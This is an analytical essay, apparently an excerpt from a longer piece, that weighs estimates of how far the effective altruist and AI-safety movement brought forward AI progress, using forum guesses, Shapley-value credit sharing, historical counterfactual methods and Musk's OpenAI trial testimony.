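In a discussion of Open Philanthropy's grant in 2023, Ryan Greenblatt guessed that people with effective altruist or longtermist motives (longtermists give great weight to the far future) had sped up AI timelines by six months to three years by working at one lab, OpenAI. He said this was more than most people he talked to believed.

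Greenblatt thought the grant was quite likely the best one Open Philanthropy had made, because of the influence it bought. He guessed that having those people at OpenAI was good on balance, though he didn't think their capabilities work was good in itself. Someone else in the same discussion concluded that the grant looked even worse if the speed-up was anywhere near that large.

He didn't show how he reached his range. The low end, six months, matches the top of the three to six months estimated above for Dario Amodei's circle. The high end, three years, is much harder to support. If the field made up half of any delay, OpenAI's safety-minded staff would have to have sped things up by six years. Without them, the first model like GPT-3 would have come out in 2026. But Microsoft had already built a model a tenth of that size before GPT-3 appeared.

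Remmelt Ellen's guess of at least a few years sounds similar, but he removes the whole of OpenAI rather than part of its staff, and he estimates when a ChatGPT-like product would have arrived rather than AGI. He thinks Amodei's circle removed most of the bottlenecks, first at OpenAI and then by competing with it. He described his essay as the case against Anthropic's founders, not a balanced analysis.

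To compare the two estimates, suppose Ellen's "few years" means three. If the entire field followed OpenAI and later made up half the delay, AGI would have come 18 months later without the company. If only a third of the field's growth depended on OpenAI, the same calculation gives a delay of six months. Both figures fall within Greenblatt's range.

A more recent essay, *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* (2026), calls RLHF and the scaling laws essential for building dangerous AI but gives no figure and says the counterfactual is unknown. It compares the safety community unfavourably with the physicist Leo Szilard, who realized in the 1930s that a nuclear chain reaction could make a bomb and urged his colleagues to keep the idea quiet. But Szilard's case also supports the replacement argument, because he asked Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris to hold back its results on neutrons in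 early 1939 and the group published them that spring anyway.

### A late product and an early AGI

Chatbots could have arrived years later without AGI arriving any later. *The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline* is a story in which nobody took AGI seriously outside science fiction, and DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic never existed. Google, Microsoft and a few Chinese labs still develop language models, but they treat them as dull office software. Most people first hear of them in spring 2025, about two and a half years after ChatGPT's actual release.

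The late start makes each step cheaper. A model as big as GPT-4 costs companies in the story millions of dollars instead of a hundred million or more. By the beginning of 2027 they are spending billions on 2027's chips. The story ends with AI roughly as advanced as *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario published in 2025, predicted, but with far less safety work done.

The essay concedes that none of this is evidence. The story's conclusion also depends on ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, licensing its technology to Intel, Nvidia and others during the pandemic, so that the industry can expand quickly once demand arrives. A world without AI safety would give ASML no added reason to do that. If ASML had kept its monopoly, and years of weaker demand had left fewer factories, the late starters would have been short of chips. The conclusion holds only if they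 make up nearly all of a two-and-a-half-year delay, and it seems more likely that they would make up half.

### The figures together

The table collects the numerical estimates, including the earlier ones about single AI models. None of the large estimates is backed by a quantitative model. They come from forum comments and essays, often by people expressing how they felt after a hard year for the movement.

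| Who | Missing from the imagined world | What comes later | By how much | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightcone thread, 2023, probably Habryka | What people close to the rationalists did | AGI | About a 3% chance of more than 10 years | Cheap hardware would tempt someone within a decade |
| Same thread, a second participant | The same | AGI | About 5 years on average | None given |
| Same thread, a third participant | The same | AGI | Thought others meant 10–40 years | None given |
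| Same thread, a fourth participant | A head start of up to 10 years | AGI | Less than 4 years | Late starters have better chips |
| EA Forum commenter | Yudkowsky | Someone else's first thoughts about AGI | 3–5 years | Illustration only |
| Greenblatt, 2023 | Safety-minded staff at OpenAI | AI timelines in general | 6 months to 3 years | Their labour far outweighs the grant |
| Ellen, 2025 | OpenAI | A ChatGPT-like product | At least a few years | Nobody else was ready to scale |
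| *The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline* | All three labs and all public worry about AGI | Popular language models | About 2½ years | Other firms see only office software |
| Same essay | The same | AGI | About zero | Late starters have better chips |
| Cottier | OpenAI's early bet on scale | GPT-3 | 11 months | Trends in computing power, and an expert's view |
| Christiano, 2023 | ChatGPT | AGI | 1–4 weeks | Small share of all AI investment |
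| Habryka, 2023 | ChatGPT | AGI | 8–16 weeks | It drew in money and started a race |

Habryka's estimates fall at both ends of the range, but they are compatible. He can believe that ChatGPT alone sped up AI progress by a few months and also that there is a small chance the movement as a whole sped it up by a decade.

Converting everything to the date of AGI, and sorting by what is missing, leaves much less disagreement.

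| Missing from the imagined world | Delay to AGI |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1–16 weeks |
| OpenAI, or its safety-minded staff | 6 months to 3 years |
| The whole movement | About zero to 5 years |

All the estimates of a year or more rely on something like the shift model. The additive model can't produce them, because the movement never had enough money or staff to supply a year of the whole field's current effort. Christiano's estimate of weeks is closer to the additive model, because he treated ChatGPT as a modest addition to AI investment. Dustin Moskovitz doubted that his grant had sped up AI at all and didn't estimate a length of time.

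The dispute within the last row is about how much later the boom would have started and how much of that delay the field would have made up. If the boom had started five years later, AGI would be delayed by five years with no catch-up, two and a half years with half, and not at all with full catch-up. The people in the thread mostly argued about catch-up and assumed the late start. I think the late start deserves more doubt, because Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were all building larger language models by 2020.

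### Why the parts add up to less than the whole

The rough estimates from the earlier sections add up to about four to ten months, much less than five years. They are two to six weeks for the Singularity Summit's part in DeepMind, days to five weeks for the OpenAI grant, two and a half weeks to a month for Anthropic's early money, three to six months for the scaling work at OpenAI, and one to two weeks for RLHF.

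That sum could be too low, because the labs could have replaced one another. Suppose that without OpenAI, DeepMind would have made the big bet on language models a year later, and that without either lab, an ordinary company would have made it four years later than OpenAI did. Removing only OpenAI delays the bet by one year and removing only DeepMind doesn't delay it, so the separate estimates add up to one year. Removing both delays it by four years. Anyone who imagines the whole movement gone also removes the backups, and will reasonably arrive at a larger estimate.

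The sum also counts some things twice. Part of DeepMind's effect was provoking Musk to help found OpenAI, which then trained most of Anthropic's founders. Missing backups still seem the more serious error. A total of one to two years is easy to defend if DeepMind and OpenAI would both have been absent or much smaller.

People also disagree about what counts as work on capabilities. Safety-minded researchers wrote a small share of the field's papers, but their contribution looks far larger if it includes helping to create labs. Some people who accept that the past effect was large expect a small one from now on, because nearly everyone in AI has now heard of AGI and a new convert adds little. Others reply that most researchers only repeat what has become respectable, and that the few who think independently about advanced AI still set the direction for everyone else.

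### People who don't regret a speed-up

The economist Tyler Cowen quoted Habryka's message in *EA, AI, and the rationality community*, a post on his blog Marginal Revolution, and gave it "a different valence". He congratulated the movement on its influence, which he called truly remarkable, but didn't estimate how large it was. He argued that nobody can separate interest in funding AI safety from AI progress, because without progress there would be no real interest in safety. He also thought that people who warn of doom speed AI up by handing the subject to national security officials, who won't want their country to fall behind.

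Cowen's point about safety and progress has a more exact version. Much of the alignment research from before large language models assumed that AGI would behave like an ordinary computer program, and may turn out to be useless. If so, the time that matters runs from the first good language models to AGI, and an early start could lengthen it. Say that language models came *x* years sooner, that AGI will come *x*(1 − *c*) years sooner because the field would have caught up a share *c*, and that a year of the older research is worth a fraction *w* of a year of the newer kind. The change in useful preparation is

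$$-w\,x + x - x(1-c) = x\,(c - w)$$

An early start therefore gains preparation time whenever *c* is greater than *w*. With half the delay made up, language models arriving three years sooner add 18 months of useful work if the older research was worthless, and lose 18 months if it was just as good. But *c* may be zero. One person who discussed this idea guessed that language models always arrive a fairly predictable time before AGI, because they are useful enough to drive its development. If so, both dates move together, and the early start only loses whatever the older research was worth. The formula also leaves out how many people do the research and how hard the labs are racing, so it can't show that the early start was safe.

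Some participants in the Lightcone thread weighed the speed-up against what the movement had achieved. The one who had expected figures of 10 to 40 years wouldn't trade LessWrong's whole history, including its account of the alignment problem, for five more years. This participant guessed that direct work on the problem would have been about 100 times smaller without that history. The reader who argued for the 48-month limit thought the movement had lost a few years but gained several leading labs that at least claim to care about safety, and couldn't confidently call that a bad trade.

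The verdict also depends on how dangerous AI is. Another participant in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* had lowered their estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe from 80% to between 1% and 10%, and concluded that Habryka and Pace had done far more good than they believed. Someone that optimistic could accept the five-year figure and think the speed-up was good.

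## Why are these counterfactuals hard to settle?

Nobody can observe when a milestone would have arrived without a given grant or hire. The release dates of GPT-3 and ChatGPT are known, so only the counterfactual dates have to be guessed. For AGI, both dates are guesses, because AGI may not have arrived yet and people disagree about what would count.

AI has only one history, so there is no comparison group like the untreated patients in a drug trial. *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis* (Levy, 2015) quotes the philosopher Nelson Goodman's claim that a counterfactual "can never be subjected to any direct empirical test".

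Most of the speed-ups estimated so far would be hard to detect even if someone could rerun history. Suppose that luck alone, such as an illness or an experiment that happens to work, typically shifts a milestone by about a year (*σ*) from one rerun to the next. To have an 80% chance of detecting a speed-up of *δ* at the usual standard of statistical significance, a researcher would need *n* histories with the money and *n* without it, where

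$$n \approx 2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

Detecting a six-week speed-up would take about 1,200 histories with effective altruist money and talent and 1,200 without, while a single pair would be enough to detect a five-year speed-up. We can observe only one history, so estimates measured in weeks depend almost entirely on models and assumptions, and more detail about what happened can't confirm them directly.

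### When either investor would have been enough

The usual test of a cause is whether the result would have happened but for that cause. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, writes it as a formula:

$$\text{impact of an agent} = \text{value of the world} - \text{value of the world without the agent}$$

The counterfactual test is misleading when a cause has a backup. Suppose a lab needs one investor to open, and a safety-minded investor and a venture fund are each willing to provide all the money. If either refuses, the other pays. The test therefore gives each of them an impact of zero, even though the lab would never open if both refused.

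Counterfactual estimates can also give too much credit. If the lab needed money from both investors, it would fail if any one of the three parties were missing, so each could claim full credit for the lab.

Sempere prefers the Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley. It imagines the parties joining one at a time, gives all the credit to whoever makes the lab possible by joining, and averages over every possible order. When either investor would be enough, the six orders are:

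| First | Second | Third | Who makes the lab possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | Safety-minded investor | Venture fund | Safety-minded investor |
| Founders | Venture fund | Safety-minded investor | Venture fund |
| Safety-minded investor | Founders | Venture fund | Founders |
| Safety-minded investor | Venture fund | Founders | Founders |
| Venture fund | Founders | Safety-minded investor | Founders |
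| Venture fund | Safety-minded investor | Founders | Founders |

The founders get 2/3 of the credit and each investor gets 1/6. The shares add up to exactly one lab, which avoids double-counting, as *Shapley values an introductory example* points out. With *k* willing investors, each gets

$$\frac{1}{k(k+1)}$$

A lone willing investor, which may be close to DeepMind's position in 2010, gets half the credit. One of ten gets less than 1%.

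These shares don't measure what would have happened without a given contributor. If only the safety-minded investor refuses, the whole lab still opens, even though that investor's share is one sixth. The Shapley value divides credit for a result, which can mislead someone deciding what to do. One EA Forum commenter imagined a donor choosing between two projects. The first would save three lives, but another donor is almost certain to fund it, and it has no use for a second donation. The second would save one life and has no other donor. If the two donors to the first project share the credit equally, the Shapley value credits the donor with 1.5 lives for choosing the first project and one for choosing the second, yet the donor does more good by choosing the second.

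An investor deciding alone whether to back a lab should ask what would happen if only they refused, while investors deciding together should ask what would happen if they all refused. Some decision theories hold that people who reason alike should also ask the group's question, even if they decide separately.

The shares also depend on who counts as one party. If the lab has three indispensable founders, counting them separately instead of as one party lowers each investor's share from 1/6 to 1/20, even though the lab itself is the same.

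### What exactly is missing?

Virmajoki (2020), in *Squeezing Water out of Stones*, asks what would have happened at breakfast if there had been no oatmeal in the kitchen. The answer depends on why there was none. If Virmajoki hadn't gone shopping, there would probably have been no bread either, but if the children had eaten the oatmeal, there would still have been bread.

Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI can disappear in several ways too, and different things go with it.

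| What is missing | What else changes |
|---|---|
| The $30 million alone | OpenAI has less cash, but keeps the endorsement and has Karnofsky on its board |
| Open Philanthropy's decision to back OpenAI | The endorsement and the board seat go too, and the money pays for something else, perhaps safety research |
| Any willingness by Moskovitz and his advisers to back frontier labs | Anthropic also loses part of its first round |
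| The whole movement and the older circle around Yudkowsky | Many of the labs' early staff, backers and ideas go, and so do much of the safety research and many of the warnings |

Moskovitz and his critics can disagree about the grant's effect because they have different rows in mind. The estimate of a few days to five weeks belongs to the first row, since it covers only the grant's cash. Virmajoki accepts holding some consequences fixed in this way while others vary, as long as whoever makes the claim says which.

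To assess a counterfactual, Virmajoki would generally remove only the thing in question and leave everything else the same. That works for a single donation but is much harder for a whole movement. Levy illustrates why with the claim that a democratic Soviet Union would have prevented the Cold War. Anything that could have made the Soviet Union democratic by 1945 would have changed so much else that nobody could credit democracy with preventing the Cold War.

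A world without any organized worry about AI has the same problem. The worry is older than the movement, since the mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965 a machine that could design better machines and leave human intelligence far behind. Anyone who imagines history without effective altruists and Yudkowsky's circle has to explain why nobody else took up the idea, and whatever stopped them might also have changed how many people wanted to build such a machine. The largest published estimates, a decade or more, are for this world, and they have the least evidence behind them.

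Different parts of the movement may have pushed in opposite directions. If its money and staff brought AGI forward by a year, and its warnings eventually delay AGI by two months, the net speed-up is ten months. A world without the movement would also lack its alignment research, so people could be less prepared for AGI even if it arrived later.

Many critics seem to imagine a world in which the same people saw the danger, did the research and gave the warnings, but stayed out of the labs. That changes history less than removing the movement would. It is also the right comparison for judging whether those people made a mistake, because they could have chosen it.

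### Would something else have set it off?

Historians often name a Vietcong attack on an American base at Pleiku in 1965 as an important cause of the wider war in Vietnam. McGeorge Bundy, then the US national security adviser, compared such attacks to streetcars, because anyone who missed one could expect another soon. Levy calls this a "redirecting" counterfactual, one that brings history back to its original course.

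According to the replacement argument, if one early AI investor had not come along, another would have. People who believe in a large speed-up think AI was more like Europe in 1914 as the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow describes it. Lebow argues that the First World War would almost certainly not have happened without the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand. He thinks that by 1917 Russia's growing strength would have forced Germany to adopt a defensive plan, and the danger would have eased. Levy replies that Germany's leaders could see this coming, which gave them a reason to fight before it happened.

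Levy's reply matters for AI because it doesn't depend on another accident. If OpenAI hadn't existed, people who feared that Google would control AI would still have had a reason to start a competitor, and that reason would have grown stronger as Google's lead became more obvious.

An outcome that began with a lucky event might have happened without it. Al Gore lost the American presidency in 2000 by a few hundred votes in Florida, but Levy cites a detailed study by Frank Harvey which concludes that Gore would probably have invaded Iraq, as George W. Bush did. Similarly, DeepMind's start was fragile, because Hassabis could easily have missed his minute with Peter Thiel, but that is little evidence that missing it would have changed the date of AGI.

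Long chains of events make this worse. Someone could trace ChatGPT back to the Singularity Summit, since the Summit led to Thiel's investment, which led to DeepMind, which alarmed Musk, who helped start OpenAI, which built ChatGPT. That is five links. If each has a 70% chance of being indispensable, and the chances are independent, the chance that all five are is

$$0.7^5 \approx 17\%$$

The Summit could still have made ChatGPT arrive sooner, even if ChatGPT would have been built without it. But even if each step in that story seems likely, the chance that all of them happened may be low.

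Dated plans are the best evidence of whether rivals would have built their models without OpenAI. If a rival had budgeted for a model before OpenAI announced its own, the rival's model was already on its way. If the budget appeared only afterwards, OpenAI probably prompted the rival's model, or at least sped it up. The public record contains evidence of both. Google had described its chatbot LaMDA before ChatGPT came out, but its leaders didn't act on Jeff Dean's proposal for one giant model until ChatGPT alarmed them.

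Cases where a backer left also provide some evidence. Other investors paid for DeepMind's 2013 round after Thiel stopped funding it, and other donors kept OpenAI going after Musk stopped. These cases suggest that a lab with staff and results could replace a backer, but they can't show that it would have opened without one. The fact that people often make the same inventions independently is slight evidence that others would have had the same ideas, and weaker evidence that others would have funded the work needed to test them.

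Hindsight also favours the streetcar picture because, as Levy notes, people who know how something turned out tend to think it was always likely. Few investors in 2018 seem to have believed that somebody was bound to fund large language models, though this is easy to believe after a boom costing hundreds of billions of dollars a year. What investors wrote at the time is therefore better evidence than their later recollections.

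### Can the witnesses be trusted?

Most of what we know about these decisions comes from people with something at stake. Investors and lab staff who fear AI would prefer to have been replaceable, because that would mean they did little harm. Critics have a stronger case against joining or funding labs if earlier funders and staff made a decisive difference. Levy uses the phrase "counterfactuals of convenience" for imagined histories that people choose because they support their existing views.

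Vanity complicates these estimates, because the claim that a small movement brought AGI forward by years is a serious accusation but also implies that the movement is very important. Tyler Cowen read Oliver Habryka's version of the claim as grounds for congratulation. Habryka belongs to the community he was criticizing, so his interests are mixed.

How people describe their influence on AI can depend on the setting. In his lawsuit against OpenAI, Elon Musk accused the other founders of exploiting his gift, so he had a reason to make his part in starting the lab sound as large as possible, even though someone who says AI could kill everyone might be expected to play it down. He told jurors that he "came up with the idea, the name, recruited the key people" (Gold, Delouya and Maruf, 2026, *Takeaways from day 1 of the Elon Musk and Sam Altman trial*). OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, had the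 opposite incentive and described Musk as an infrequent visitor who offered advice and sometimes "yelled at people for not moving fast enough".

According to The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned 'charity' mission*, Musk also said OpenAI had depended on his contacts for computing power, and that only he could get Microsoft's Satya Nadella to pick up the phone. Musk's contacts may have mattered in the early years, but Microsoft didn't invest until July 2019, more than a year after he left OpenAI's board.

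In the same testimony he said OpenAI exists because Google's co-founder Larry Page called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans than about AI. Both statements can be true, because a result can have any number of necessary conditions, and Musk and Page's insult would then both be necessary for OpenAI to exist. Levy warns against treating the most memorable condition as the most important, just as a dropped pass at the end of a football game isn't necessarily why the team lost.

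The verdict doesn't show which account of Musk's role is right, because the jury decided only whether he sued in time. The jurors deliberated for less than two hours, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*.

The trial did make many emails and financial records public, though, and no similar release exists for DeepMind or Anthropic. We therefore know most about OpenAI, because its founders fell out. Even there, Moskovitz wasn't sure what he could legally say about the board seat, and outsiders can't read the 2016 messages he consulted before defending the grant.

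Some of the missing records could settle particular points. Anthropic's founders presumably know whether they turned away investors in 2021 and how much those investors offered. Google must have records of what it planned to spend on language models before GPT-3. Until someone publishes this information, documents written before anyone was arguing about blame deserve extra weight, as do statements that hurt the speaker's own case. Tallinn, for example, admitted that the criticism of his investments is fair if they are judged as a shared policy. Altman's 2015 email to Musk is early enough, but he wrote it to win over a rich man, so it is better evidence of what he proposed than of his reasons.

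### Testing Musk's claim

Political scientists have tried to make counterfactual arguments less arbitrary. Tetlock and Belkin (2020), in a book first published in 1996, proposed six criteria for a good counterfactual. It should state the cause and effect clearly, rest on assumptions that are consistent with one another, and change as little known history as possible. It should also fit established theories and statistics, and have testable implications for other cases. Levy adds that a counterfactual shouldn't reach too far into the future.

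Musk's claim that OpenAI would not exist without him is ambiguous. It could mean that Altman would have started no lab at all, or that he would have started a weaker one without Ilya Sutskever, whom Musk says he recruited from Google. A more precise version is that if Musk had turned down Altman's proposal in the summer of 2015, no similar non-profit lab would have existed by the end of 2016.

That version departs very little from what happened. Musk was already running Tesla and SpaceX, and it is easy to imagine him replying to an email that he was too busy.

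The assumptions behind a counterfactual can be hard to reconcile. The standard cautionary example is the economist Robert Fogel's calculation of how the American economy would have grown without railways, which supposed that cars would have arrived earlier to fill the gap. The philosopher Jon Elster objected that a country with the technology to build cars could also have built railways. Musk's claim has a similar weakness. It assumes that Altman would still have wanted a rival to Google but would have given up after one refusal, even though he ran Y Combinator and knew many rich people.

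Other donors together gave OpenAI about twice what Musk gave, but that doesn't show OpenAI could have done without him, since some of them may have given because he was involved. A counterfactual that removes Musk should also remove some of the donors and researchers he attracted. Donors kept giving in 2018, after he had stopped his regular payments, so at least some were willing to give without him by then. But OpenAI already had a staff and a reputation, and the same donors may not have given to a new lab without him.

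DeepMind and Anthropic both started without Musk, which suggests that a lab aiming at AGI didn't need him in particular. Each did need at least one wealthy backer who took AGI seriously when most investors didn't. Altman would probably have found such a backer by the end of 2016, though OpenAI might have started with less money and without Sutskever. Musk's claim therefore seems too strong for OpenAI's existence but more reasonable for its early quality. Extending it to the date of ChatGPT, seven years after OpenAI opened, would add a lot of guesswork.

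The result would be less reassuring for the people who had warned about AI. Altman could have carried on without Musk, but both men gave the danger of AI as a reason for starting the lab. Without the warnings, OpenAI might have lost both Musk and Altman, his most likely replacement.
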